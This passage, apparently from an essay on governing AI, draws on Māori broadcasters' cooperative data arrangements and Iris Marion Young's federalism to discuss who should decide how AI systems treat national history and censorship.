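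Māori broadcasters already work together in roughly this way. In 2021 Te Hiku released an app that carries every iwi station in the country, while each station keeps control of its own material. Te Hiku's research project, Papa Reo, is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools and keep their data, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. These are agreements between small groups, with no central Māori authority over them. Young recommends such direct links alongside ordinary federation.

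Young's proposal fits AI less well in two respects. First, she designed it for peoples, who should meet as equals, and a company is not a people. The company should be heard on what is technically possible and what it costs, but should have no vote on how schools teach a nation's history. Second, Young would let the units decide together when to intervene to stop one of them from dominating its own members. If governments that censor held most of the seats on a joint body, they could vote to excuse one another and to make the company censor for them all. Such a body would have to apply Holder's test to its own members and turn away governments that do not let their people take part.
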